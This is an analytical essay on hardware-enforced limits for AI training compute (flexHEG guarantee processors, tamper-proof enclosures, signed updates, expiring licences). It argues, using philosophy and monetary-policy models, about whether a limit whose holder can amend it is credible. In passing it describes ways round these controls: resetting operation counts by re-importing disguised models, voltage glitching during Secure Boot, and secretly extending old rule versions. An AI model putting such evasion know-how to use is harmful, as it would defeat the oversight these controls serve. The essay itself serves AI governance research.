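# Whether a Hardware-Enforced Commitment Can Be Credible If Its Rules Can Be Updated

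## Hardware-enforced commitments and how their rules are updated

A hardware-enforced commitment is a promise about future computing that a device enforces by blocking anything that would break a stated rule. The idea comes from AI governance. Training the largest AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips, or accelerators, which only a handful of firms can make, and several research groups have proposed building limits into those chips. A company or state could then promise a competitor that it will stay within a limit, and the competitor would not have to rely on trust. Most of the designs also include an update channel, which is an authorised way to change the rule, or the code that enforces it, after the chip is in use. Engineers want one because code has bugs and because nobody knows which rules will still make sense in three years. The drawback is that somebody can use the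 channel to lift the limit.

Suppose an AI developer, A, promises its rival B to keep every training run below a set amount of computation for twelve months, and A's chips enforce the limit. B slows its own work in return. B is then the relying party, the one that changes its conduct because it expects the rule to hold. In month seven, A's engineers come up with a design that needs twice the permitted computation, and B wants to know what stops them from training it.

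### The flexHEG design

The most detailed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple devised the concept, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main studies of it. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two requirements. There must be no practical way to bypass the check and keep the chip usable, even through expert physical tampering. And the people who decide the rules must be able to change them without new hardware. Together these requirements create a problem, because a design that keeps out physical attackers still lets anyone with the right signature change the rules.

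*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts that a manufacturer would add to an accelerator. One is a guarantee processor, a small and preferably open-source computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It reads the instructions and data passing in and out and can block them. The other is a secure enclosure around both the guarantee processor and the AI chip.

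A's limit shows how the first part works. The usual measure of a training run is its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches a way to count them across a whole data centre. Each guarantee processor starts a log at zero and records the operations of its own chip. When that chip sends data to another, the processor sends its log first. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher figure for each of the others. The log has to list every chip separately because a single running total would count some work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations, passes the result to a second that does 1,000, and gets it back, a single counter would read 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the log takes up only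 about 30 megabytes. The rule is then to block any operation that would push the total past the threshold.

A could evade the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back in disguised as fresh data, which would reset it. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring an audited explanation for incoming data, or else delaying it for months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, they estimate that reaching 10^27 by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months. At that rate, A could still reach roughly four times its limit within the year covered by its promise to B. The delay would only slow this kind of cheating, so preventing it would depend on the audit.

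The enclosure is meant to protect against physical attack. A mesh of fine conductors runs through its wall, and drilling changes the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which sensors detect. A battery powers the sensors if the main power is cut. If they detect a breach, the system erases its secret keys and destroys the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors into it or by setting off a reactive material on its surface. How well this would work is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on the market with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report of anyone breaking them, but they think a determined state could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

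### What exists so far

No manufacturer offers the full design. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but it was never meant to meet all the security requirements. The memo of the same month expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* graded twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that flexHEG-based claims, on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches each still "requires R&D". It gave a lower grade, "speculative", to a scheme in which several parties must sign before a training run can start. Three months later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeated the verdict that enforcement mechanisms remain mostly policy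 proposals.

Deployment would be slow even with a willing manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones in frontier AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, six of which already include kill switches or licences that a chip needs to keep running.

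The update mechanism, by contrast, uses ordinary commercial technology. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has secret keys fused in at the factory, checks at start-up that its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) is signed, and can report what it is running. So the technology for changing the rules is considerably more developed than the technology for enforcing them.

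### How a signed update works

The holder is the party, or group acting together, with the power to authorize an update. If the holder wants to raise A's limit, the procedure closely resembles a phone software update.

1. The holder prepares a file with the new code or rule and computes its hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length. Altering a single character of the file gives a different hash.
2. The holder signs the hash with a signing key, a secret number. The device has carried the matching public key since assembly. With the public key it can check a signature but not produce one.
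3. The device computes the hash afresh from the file it received and checks the signature against it. A flexHEG device could count signatures from different authorized signers and accept the file only when there are enough of them (k-of-n approval).
4. At every start-up the device checks the signature again before it runs the code, a feature that engineers call Secure Boot. Attackers' favourite trick is to disturb the supply voltage at the exact instant of this check, so that a false signature passes.
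5. The device compares the file's version number with a number in protected memory and rejects older versions. This is rollback protection.
6. On request, the device signs a statement of which code and rules it is running, using a key of its own. This is attestation, and it lets B confirm from a distance what A's chips will and will not do.

These checks cover who signed the file and the order of the versions, but not what the new rule permits. Rollback protection keeps A from reinstalling last year's looser limit, but the holder can put the same limit in a new file with a higher version number, and the device will accept it. Attestation shows B a change only after it has happened. An update can also change the list of authorized signers, as Petrie and Aarne point out, so the current holder can give someone else the power to sign updates.

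### Why some updates need forcing

A device will accept an update with a valid signature, but someone still has to install it. On most devices, the operator downloads an update when convenient, or never. This does no harm if the chips only report on their use, because the attestation includes the version in force. But if the chips are supposed to enforce the rule, an operator who dislikes the new version can keep the old one.

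If updates are voluntary, A would install one that raised its limit but not one that lowered it. The rule can therefore only become more permissive, which is what B worries about.

A chip's owner can block a remote command to stop it, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. The device periodically needs a new signed licence, and each licence sets a minimum version number. If the licence expires or the installed version is below the minimum, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator. This doesn't require an internet connection, because a technician can bring the licence on a memory stick.

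An operator can ignore a rule change until its current licence expires, which could take up to three months with three-month licences. Shorter licences reduce this delay but mean more work for everyone who runs a data centre. A device that measures the licence period in processor cycles instead of calendar time would let its operator leave chips idle and save the unused licensed cycles for later.

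A variant in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes an expiry date in each update, perhaps a month away for early versions and longer once the code is stable. To prevent every chip from locking down if the signers cannot agree on the next version, the proposal lets a smaller number of them extend the current one. A signer could exploit this by publicly approving a stricter version, secretly extending the old one, and continuing to use it in a few of its own data centres. Attestation would expose this on any chip that B can query, so the signer would have to claim that the chips in question went missing in transit.

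Forced updates add little to A's twelve-month promise if the limit is right on the first day, because B then only needs the limit not to be loosened. They matter more if the enforcement code has a flaw that lets A evade the limit. A has no reason to hurry to install a patch for such a flaw, and an expiring licence gives it one.

### Verification and enforcement

The same hardware can be used for verification, which shows what somebody did with a chip, and for enforcement, which limits what they can do with it next.

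For verification, the guarantee processors issue signed receipts for each piece of work. A can prove that no oversized run took place on its chips by showing that the receipts account for the full capacity of its data centres and that none belongs to such a run. This only requires an enclosure that shows signs of opening, since an inspector can find the damage afterwards. Promises about future use require a stronger enclosure that disables the chip before an intruder gets past the rule. Petrie and Aarne observe that the owner could otherwise make the promise and later remove the guarantee system.

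With verification alone, B can learn on the first of July that A kept to the limit through June, but it learns nothing about July. From then on, B's threat to speed up again is what restrains A, and the chip has no part in that. Enforcement is needed for the chip itself to hold A to the limit in the future, and it covers only the chips that carry the mechanism. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding hidden chips as a separate problem, and say it is the first to become unmanageable as the computation needed for a violation shrinks.

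Enforcement is not the better choice in every respect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leans towards verification between rival states, on the strength of a small model. Set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let U be the value of winning an unrestrained race, d the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win. Losing counts as zero. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

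U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, the agreement is stable while w stays below 0.74. Under verification, w should be near one half, because the other side sees the breach and responds at once. Under enforcement, a side that secretly finds a way around its own chips gains a lead while its rival's chips are still locked, so w rises. The result depends heavily on guesses. If U is 2 instead of 1.5, the agreement is stable only while w stays below 0.56.

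The argument is sound within its scope, but it covers broken hardware and mutual promises. In the example, only A's chips carry a lock, so B is free to respond whenever it learns of a breach. B's difficulty is instead that a holder can loosen the rule through the update channel without breaking anything, while the chips keep working as their makers intended.

### Two fears about the same key

People who distrust update channels have different fears. B fears that an update will loosen the rule, while A, who owns the chips, fears that an update will tighten it or that a licence will fail to arrive and a data centre will stop working.

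Most of the flexHEG literature on abuse concerns chip owners' fears. In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues worried that owners might have to install ever more restrictive rules. They proposed requiring a quorum to sign updates, or always letting chips fall back on a minimal set of rules that nobody can revoke. By 2025 the group thought that limits on the content of future updates were probably not feasible in early versions, and it leaned towards chips with no forced updates. Ansari objects to remote shutdown on political grounds, arguing that many states will not accept a switch under foreign control.

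These remedies protect A but may not protect B, even though the same signing key can produce both the update A fears and the one B fears. Making updates voluntary removes almost all of A's fear but none of B's, because A will accept any update that frees it from the promised limit. A fallback that A may always use reassures B only if the fallback is at least as strict as that limit.

### Who holds the key, and what B should believe

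The holder is a design choice. Petrie and colleagues allow for anything from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. For A and B, there are five possible holders.

- **A itself.** The lock then stops a thief or a disobedient employee. It does not stop A's own management from changing its mind.
- **The chip maker.** This is close to the position today, since accelerators with Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A is also one of the manufacturer's customers.
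- **A government.** It could act through licences or through the rule itself, and it may want A to win.
- **Several parties together.** B might be one of them.
- **No one.** The device has no update channel for the rule, or it has a fixed-term lock that even its owner cannot lift before a set date. Any mistake in the rule then stays for the whole term.

B needs a probability to decide how far to slow down, so a yes-or-no answer about whether A is "really" bound in each case is of little use to it. The credibility of A's promise is the probability that a well-informed B assigns to the limit holding for the full twelve months.

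Let q be the chance that A gets around the hardware, and u the chance that the holder authorizes a looser rule before the year is out. If the two are independent, the commitment's credibility is (1 − q) × (1 − u). Better enclosures and better counting reduce q but don't affect u.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware is perfect, so that q is zero, and that the holder has a 3 percent chance of giving way in any one month. The limit's credibility, meaning the probability that it survives twelve months, is then 0.97^12, or about 69 percent. Suppose also that B would lose three times as much from a broken promise as it would gain from a kept one. Slowing down is then worthwhile for B only if credibility exceeds 75 percent, so B should decline. If the monthly chance were 1 percent instead, credibility would rise to about 89 percent, enough for B to accept, even though the holder could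 still change the rule on any day. The remaining questions are how far an update channel lowers this probability, and whether the choice of holder and the conditions on an update can bring it back to a level at which B would act.

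## The argument that a rule its holder can amend commits no one

A sceptic about update channels would say that B need not estimate u, the chance that the holder authorizes a looser rule, because a holder who can lift A's limit will do so as soon as that pays. On this view, the limit will last exactly as long as it would have on A's bare word. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that A would gain by breaking the limit at some point in the twelve months. Without special chips, the promise has a credibility of 40 percent. If A installs the chips but holds the signing key, the money spent on enclosures does not raise that figure.

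Philosophers have long argued that someone who can cancel an obligation at will does not really have one. Economists have argued that even a well-meaning and far-sighted planner will come to want to cancel it. The sceptic needs both claims, because a power to cancel that nobody wanted to use would not harm B.

### Hobbes on the power to release

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the law of the land. A sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes concluded that he was therefore free all along: "he is free, that can be free when he will." He thought the same was true of anyone whose only obligation is to himself, because "he that can bind, can release".

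In the same chapter, Hobbes wrote that old laws owe their force to the ruler who now lets them continue, not to the ruler who first made them. By that reasoning, the limit that A's engineers installed in January is in force in July only because the July holder has not signed anything else. Hobbes also mocked lawyers who thought that nobody controlled Parliament. He replied that anyone else with the right to dissolve it controls it, and through it everything it controls. The same objection applies to a chip's list of authorized signers, since whoever can rewrite the list is the real holder, whatever names are on it.

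Hobbes also argued that every law needs interpreting, and that a crafty interpreter can give it a meaning the lawmaker never intended, and so become the lawmaker. On A's chips, the interpreter is the code that counts operations. A patch could leave the limit at 10^26 but stop counting certain kinds of arithmetic. This would loosen A's rule, although B would see the same limit as before.

### Singer's premises, and a version for chips

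In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer turned Hobbes's thought into an argument about morality. His target was the belief that people owe duties to themselves. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, quotes its three premises, which come to this:

1. If one person owes another a duty, the person owed has a right.
2. Whoever has a right can give it up, and so release the person who owes the duty.
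3. Nobody can release himself from an obligation.

In a duty to oneself, the same person would owe the duty and hold the right. The second premise implies that this person could cancel the duty, and the third implies that they could not. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. Kant had noticed the same contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* recounts, but he defended such duties anyway.

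The sceptic about update channels can adapt the argument:

1. A rule commits a party only if that party cannot lift it simply by deciding to.
2. The holder can lift the rule on the chips simply by deciding to sign an update.
3. So the rule does not commit the holder.
4. If the holder is A, or does what A wants, the rule does not commit A.

A made its promise to B, and only B can release A from it. If A signs a looser limit in month seven, it wrongs B whether or not it had the key all along. But B wanted locked chips so that it would not have to depend on A's sense of duty, and the sceptic argues that the lock adds nothing to the promise when A holds the key.

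### Bound until released

Most philosophers who resist Singer's conclusion deny that duties to oneself can be waived. A smaller group accepts that people can release themselves but denies that this is a problem, and its reply is the one that matters for chips. They point out that being able to release oneself from a duty is different from already being free of it. G. A. Cohen argued against Hobbes that a lawmaker is subject to his own law until he repeals it. Connie Rosati made the same point about promises. The recipient can cancel a promise at any moment, but nobody infers that the person who made it was never under an obligation. Muñoz, who brings these replies together, adds the example of a door that would unlock itself if anyone tried the handle but is locked until someone does.

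Muñoz also tests Hobbes's slogan in the formal logic of permission, where it becomes the axiom ◊◊p → ◊p. If it is permissible to make an act permissible, the act is already permissible. Ordinary cases refute this. Someone may ask to borrow a neighbour's bike, and may ride it once she agrees, but may not ride it without asking. Similarly, A's engineers are not permitted to start an oversized run under the old limit, even if A's management could approve a new limit within hours.

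So the first premise of the adapted argument is false if it is about obligation. But Muñoz also concedes, less helpfully for B, that a duty people can waive at will gives them no reason to comply with it. A sovereign who wants free sandwiches from the bakery can pass a law that sovereigns eat free. The existing law only gives him a reason not to take sandwiches before he has changed it. Muñoz traces this to a principle he calls Stability, under which a fact counts as a reason against doing something only if its force doesn't depend on one's not doing it. A's limit fails that test. It counts against training the big model under the present rule, but not against signing an update first and training the model afterwards.

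In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab wants to save more than this. The philosopher Paul Schofield compared someone with a waivable duty to a detainee holding the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab thinks the comparison is misleading, because releasing oneself takes more than wanting to. Schaab borrows Yuliya Kanygina's example of a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado. The student has not released himself from his duty to avoid self-harm, whereas a leading scientist who takes the same drug after careful thought has. Schaab also thinks Muñoz misapplies his own principle. Suppose a driver has promised a friend a lift from the airport, and the friend would happily let the driver off. The duty lapses if the driver phones to ask, but not if the driver merely fails to turn up.

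Applied to chips, Schaab's reply makes commitment depend on how hard a valid release is. In Schaab's cases the difficulty is moral, because a rash release does not count. A chip cannot check whether a signature was rash, so it will accept a signed update that A's chief executive ordered in a panic. If one person can access the key, release takes only a few minutes. The philosophers' replies preserve A's obligation to keep the limit, but they give B no new reason to expect that A will.

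### Schelling's third party

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) cared about expectations more than obligations. He described committing oneself as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his main example, a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing this limit would not convince the seller, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

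Schelling then pointed out that the seller can undermine the scheme by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. A contract of this kind mostly changes where the negotiation happens and who takes part. It helps the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or has little incentive to give way.

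With locked chips, the third party is whoever holds the signing key, and B is in a weaker position than the house buyer because the buyer wants his bet to stand, while A wants to be rid of its limit by month seven. Suppose a higher limit is worth $500 million to A, and signing the update would cost the chip maker $50 million in lost goodwill. If A pays the chip maker any amount between those figures, both are better off. B could pay the chip maker to refuse if the overshoot would hurt B by more than $500 million. But when B agreed in month one to slow down, it did so on the understanding that it would not have to outbid A in month seven.

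### Why a sensible holder will want to amend

Time inconsistency explains why A would come to want a higher limit after freely choosing the lower one. A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best plan today but the planner will want to abandon it later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its standard form.

One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dams. Patents have the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, everyone else would be better off if the government cancelled the patent.

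The mathematics takes two periods. Let p1 and p2 be the planner's choices, x1 and x2 the public's choices, and S the overall result that everyone wants to make as large as possible. The public looks ahead, so x1 depends partly on what it expects p2 to be. A planner who waits until the second period to choose p2 treats x1 as settled and solves

∂S/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂p2 + ∂S/∂p2 = 0.

A planner who could fix p2 at the start would solve an equation with an extra term:

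∂S/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂p2 + ∂S/∂p2 + ∂x1/∂p2 × (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂x1) = 0.

The extra term measures how the later choice affects earlier behaviour through expectations. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so the term drops out. In the chip example, x1 is B's decision to slow down in month one and p2 is A's decision in month seven. B slowed down because it expected A to keep the limit. By month seven A already has the benefit of B's slowdown, so that benefit no longer affects A's decision.

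Kydland and Prescott's planner takes the whole future into account and has the same aims as the public, so they insist that short-sightedness is not to blame. The problem is that no mechanism makes later planners consider how their policy affects earlier decisions. B would therefore gain little from learning that A had appointed wiser managers, unless those managers also kept promises even when doing so was disadvantageous.

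### The inflation model, with numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the problem to one line. Each period, a monetary authority chooses inflation so as to minimise

loss = a·π²/2 − b(π − πe),

where π is inflation, πe is the inflation that people expected, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of surprise. Unexpected inflation lowers unemployment for a while, and it shrinks the real value of what the government owes. American public debt stood at about $1 trillion in 1981, so each extra point of surprise inflation was worth roughly $10 billion to the government.

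Suppose a = 1 and b = 4. Under discretion, the authority chooses inflation anew each period, taking expected inflation, πe, as given. Its loss is lowest where aπ − b = 0, so it chooses inflation of b/a = 4. This doesn't depend on πe, so the authority picks 4 whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect 4. Inflation then brings no benefit because it surprises no one, and the loss is 4²/2 = 8.

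If the authority could commit itself to a rule that people believed, actual and expected inflation would be equal and the surprise term would vanish. The best rule would then be zero inflation, with a loss of zero. But once people expect zero, the authority can do better by choosing 4. Its loss is then 8 − 16 = −8, a gain of 8 over keeping the rule. An authority that keeps a rule nobody believes has a loss of 16, the worst of these outcomes.

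| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Believed rule, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believed rule, broken | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Disbelieved rule, kept | 4 | 0 | 16 |

Each term has a counterpart in the agreement between A and B.

| In the model | In the chip example |
|---|---|
| π, inflation | How far A's training runs go past the limit |
| πe, expected inflation | The overshoot that B expects and prepares for |
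| a | How steeply A's own costs and risks rise as it scales up |
| b | What A gains from each unit of overshoot that B did not expect |
| Discretion | The holder reconsiders the limit whenever it likes |
| A believed rule | A limit that B is confident will hold |
| Breaking a believed rule | An update that raises the limit after B has slowed down |

A has an interest in locked chips because its loss is 0 instead of 8 if B believes in the limit. But once B believes in the limit and slows down, A can gain 8 by updating it. B can work this out in advance, so it expects an overshoot of 4 from the beginning and does not slow down. A's loss is then 8 again, so by keeping the key it has lost everything it hoped to gain from the chips. Barro and Gordon's earlier paper, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), classes discretion as a kind of rule that offers no guarantees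 about future behaviour. A limit that A can raise by signing a file fits that description.

The analogy is imperfect. The authority in the model wants what the public wants, and everyone shares in the benefit of surprise. B loses when A surprises it, so rivalry alone is enough to create the temptation. But the public in the model can only forecast, whereas B can retaliate. The numbers are also invented. The gain from breaking a believed rule is b²/2a, so halving b cuts it to a quarter, from 8 to 2. If A gains very little from surprise, perhaps because B is years behind, it has little reason to change the limit.

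### Moving the key moves the temptation

The natural remedy is to give the key to someone other than A. Walsh describes the equivalent for inflation, an incentive contract that makes good policy the central banker's own best choice. In the model, a fine of 4 for each point of inflation is enough. The banker then minimises π²/2 − 4(π − πe) + 4π, which is lowest at zero inflation, so the temptation to inflate seems to be gone.

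Bennett McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, replied that such contracts do not remove the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it." If no absolute means of commitment exists, he argued, the problem applies to the bank and the government taken together. In the numerical example, the government has to collect the fine. Once people expect zero inflation, the government gains 8 from surprise inflation and would rather waive the fine. McCallum repeated the claim in *Crucial issues concerning central bank independence* (1996). Jensen's formal version of 1997, which Piga summarises, added a cost of renegotiation.

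The relocation argument applies to chips almost unchanged. Because the signing key now controls the limit, B has to ask whether the keyholder will want to let A break it, rather than whether A will want to. A chip maker may well sell more chips to a customer with a higher limit, and a government may value A's lead over a foreign B as highly as A does. An independent agency looks safer, but someone appoints its directors and funds it, and Hobbes's remark about controlling the controllers applies to whoever does.

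The argument stops applying only when no one holds a key that can change the rule. McCallum's claim was conditional on there being no absolute means of commitment, which is a fair assumption about central banks, since a legislature can usually repeal the statutes that protect them. A chip with no update channel for its rule comes much closer to absolute commitment than any statute. The sceptic objects that engineers of updatable designs came close to building the means of commitment economists lacked, then added a way to undo it.

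McCallum still sees a use for institutions. The same 1995 paper argues that a central bank without binding commitments need not give in to temptation, since nothing prevents it from declining. *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) defends independent central banks on the grounds that they can be patient. Looser money raises employment within two or three months but raises prices only after a year or two, so politicians with an election coming will tend to loosen too much. An insulated bank can give proper weight to the later harm. Relocation therefore does B some good if the new holder cares less than A does about A's lead, or about A's money. The relocation argument does not identify which holders are like that, so B must find out some other way.

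### Single holders in practice

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, has shown how easily a single holder can lift a limit. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming graphics cards, it released the RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that nobody could remove the limit just by altering the driver, the program through which a computer operates the card, because the driver, chip and firmware checked one another. In March, Nvidia itself published a test driver that switched off the limit on some machines. It said it had included code for internal use by mistake, and it withdrew the driver.

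Nobody had to defeat the checks, because the file came from Nvidia, which controlled them. The episode is good evidence of how little a single holder needs to do to lift a limit. But Nvidia did not want to lift this one, so the episode is no evidence that holders give in to temptation.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. Even an accurate denial covers only the chips and firmware that exist when the company makes it. A manufacturer that signs its own firmware could add a shutdown feature later, so a Chinese buyer also has to guess what Nvidia or the American government will want in a few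 years.

Members of the US Congress have meanwhile been asking for more control over advanced AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the chips to have some means of verifying their location, such as inspections, company attestations or a signal sent when the chip comes online. The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026, when it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it, but never in writing.

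Tracking a chip does not limit what its owner can compute, but Foster plans to go further by proposing a licence for operating advanced chips, which a chip would have to verify before it could connect. Whoever issued those licences would have great power over every data centre that used the chips. Nvidia is already responding to pressure from Washington. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company announced tighter export safeguards on 30 November, as its chief executive prepared to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China. This illustrates McCallum's point, since a party abroad can rely on a promise from Nvidia only as far as Washington is willing to let the company keep it.

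According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a US federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the AI developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September 2026, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The case concerns software, so it bears on how a wary customer regards a supplier's power to make changes, but not on how well any hardware lock works.

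### What the argument assumes

The sceptic's conclusion follows if a single holder can amend the rule immediately, secretly and without losing anything by it. Hobbes allowed the sovereign to be an assembly, but only one that decides as a single body. If an update also needs B's signature, A cannot release itself. B then has the power to release A, as the recipient of a promise normally does, and the adapted version of Singer's argument fails at its second premise.

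B's speed of adjustment matters because A gains from an update only while B is unprepared. In the inflation model, the gain of 8 depends on expectations staying at zero while inflation jumps to 4. If A must announce the new limit and B can adjust fully before it takes effect, the surprise term is zero whatever A does, the loss is π²/2, and A does best by leaving the limit alone. If B can adjust only halfway in time, A's best inflation rate falls from 4 to 2, and its gain falls from 8 to 2.

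The model also assumes that changing the rule costs nothing. If signing an update costs the holder more than the 8 it would gain, the holder keeps the limit, even though it could still change the rule. Schelling allowed for such a cost. He thought that a third party whom the seller could reach only at substantial expense would make the buyer's commitment irrevocable to the extent of that expense.

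Secrecy protects A from the consequences of changing the limit. If B sees the update, it can speed up again, and it will trust A's next promise less. If A changes the limit on chips that B cannot query, B keeps expecting zero overshoot, and A can make the same gain again the next month.

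## The reply that amendment only has to be costly or unlikely

A may keep its limit even when a higher one would be worth more, because raising the limit has a cost that the sceptic leaves out. Suppose A holds the signing key and a higher limit is worth $200 million to it, but the procedure for signing one would cost it $300 million in fees, delay and lost business. A could sign at any time, but it would lose $100 million by doing so. Economists who defend independent central banks reason in the same way. They accept that a government can change the rules, and they ask how likely it is to do so.

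On the sceptic's figures, there was a 60 percent chance that A would gain by breaking its limit during the year, so A's word alone had a credibility of 40 percent. If amending the limit has a cost, and A's gain would exceed that cost in only 10 percent of possible years, credibility rises to 90 percent, even though A still holds the key.

Consent, delay and publicity all change this comparison. Requiring other people's signatures makes an update harder, a waiting period reduces what A gains from it, and publicity reduces B's trust in A. A can still amend the rules, but it has less reason to do so.

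The sceptic can answer that the holder will look for an easier way to change the rules. If raising the limit takes five signatures but replacing the list of signers takes one, A will replace the list first. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, makes a similar objection to central bank contracts, arguing that a government that could bind itself to a contract could have used the same ability to bind itself to the policy. Whatever deters amendment therefore has to be outside the holder's control.

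Political institutions can supply such costs. A divided legislature is slow to rewrite a central bank's contract, and wages and prices may adjust before it finishes, removing much of the gain from the change. Changing the European Central Bank's mandate requires a treaty that every member state ratifies. The cost can be temporary. The economists Persson and Tabellini, quoted in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi 2000), say that it must be high within the life of existing wage and price contracts. For B, the equivalent period is the time it would need to get back up to speed.

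### A fixed cost of amendment

The inflation model shows how high the cost has to be. As before, the loss is π²/2 − 4(π − πe), where π is A's actual overshoot and πe is the overshoot B expects. Suppose that the rule is zero overshoot and that A must pay a fixed amount c to change it. If A keeps the rule, its loss is 4πe. If it amends, it chooses an overshoot of 4, and its loss is

8 − 4(4 − πe) + c = 4πe − 8 + c.

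The difference is 8 − c, so the rule holds if c is at least 8. B's expectations don't affect this comparison, because 4πe appears on both sides. A would keep the limit even if B wrongly expected it to break, so in this model B's doubts cannot cause the amendment B fears.

A cost slightly below 8 is worse for A than no commitment. If c is 7, A will amend, and B will anticipate this and expect an overshoot of 4. A then loses the 8 it would lose under discretion plus the amendment cost of 7, for a total of 15. Makers of a lock therefore can't assume that a more expensive update procedure helps if the expense is still too low to prevent updates.

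### A chance of amendment

B will rarely know A's costs and gains precisely enough to tell whether they are above or below 8. Suppose instead that A amends with probability q and B knows q. A chooses an overshoot of 4 when it amends, so B expects an overshoot of 4q. A's loss is 16q if it keeps the rule and 16q − 8 if it amends, so its expected loss is 8q.

| Chance of amendment, q | Overshoot B expects | A's loss if it keeps the rule | A's loss if it amends | Average loss |
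|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | does not arise | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −7.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | does not arise | 8 | 8 |

At q = 0.25, A still gets three quarters of the benefit of a perfect commitment, since its average loss is 2 instead of 8. But in the periods when A keeps the rule, it loses 4, because B has prepared for an overshoot that doesn't happen. A holder that doesn't intend to amend the rule has the same loss if B can't tell it apart from one that might, so it has its own reason to want the rule to be harder to amend.

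A's benefit declines smoothly only if B can respond by degrees. With a 3 percent chance of amendment each month, q over the year is about 0.31, and A would keep about 69 percent of the benefit. But in the earlier example, B needed credibility above 75 percent before slowing down at all. If B can only accept or decline, A gets nothing when credibility is 69 percent, but gets most of what it wants when credibility is 76 percent.

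### Jensen's objection

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, tested the claim that amendment costs make a central bank's contract credible. In his model, a government announces a penalty that its central banker will pay for inflation. The public then sets wages, correctly anticipating how far the government will stick to that penalty. Before the banker chooses inflation, the government can change the penalty, at a "reappointment cost". Jensen found that these costs improve outcomes but do not make the best policy credible.

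This differs from the result for a fixed cost because Jensen's cost is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the change. In a simple version for chips, an overshoot of π costs A an extra kπ²/2, where k measures how steeply the cost rises. A's best overshoot is then 4/(1 + k), which is 2 if k is 1, 1 if k is 3, and zero only if k is infinite. A's loss, including the amendment cost, is 8/(1 + k), which is lower than under discretion but above zero for any finite k.

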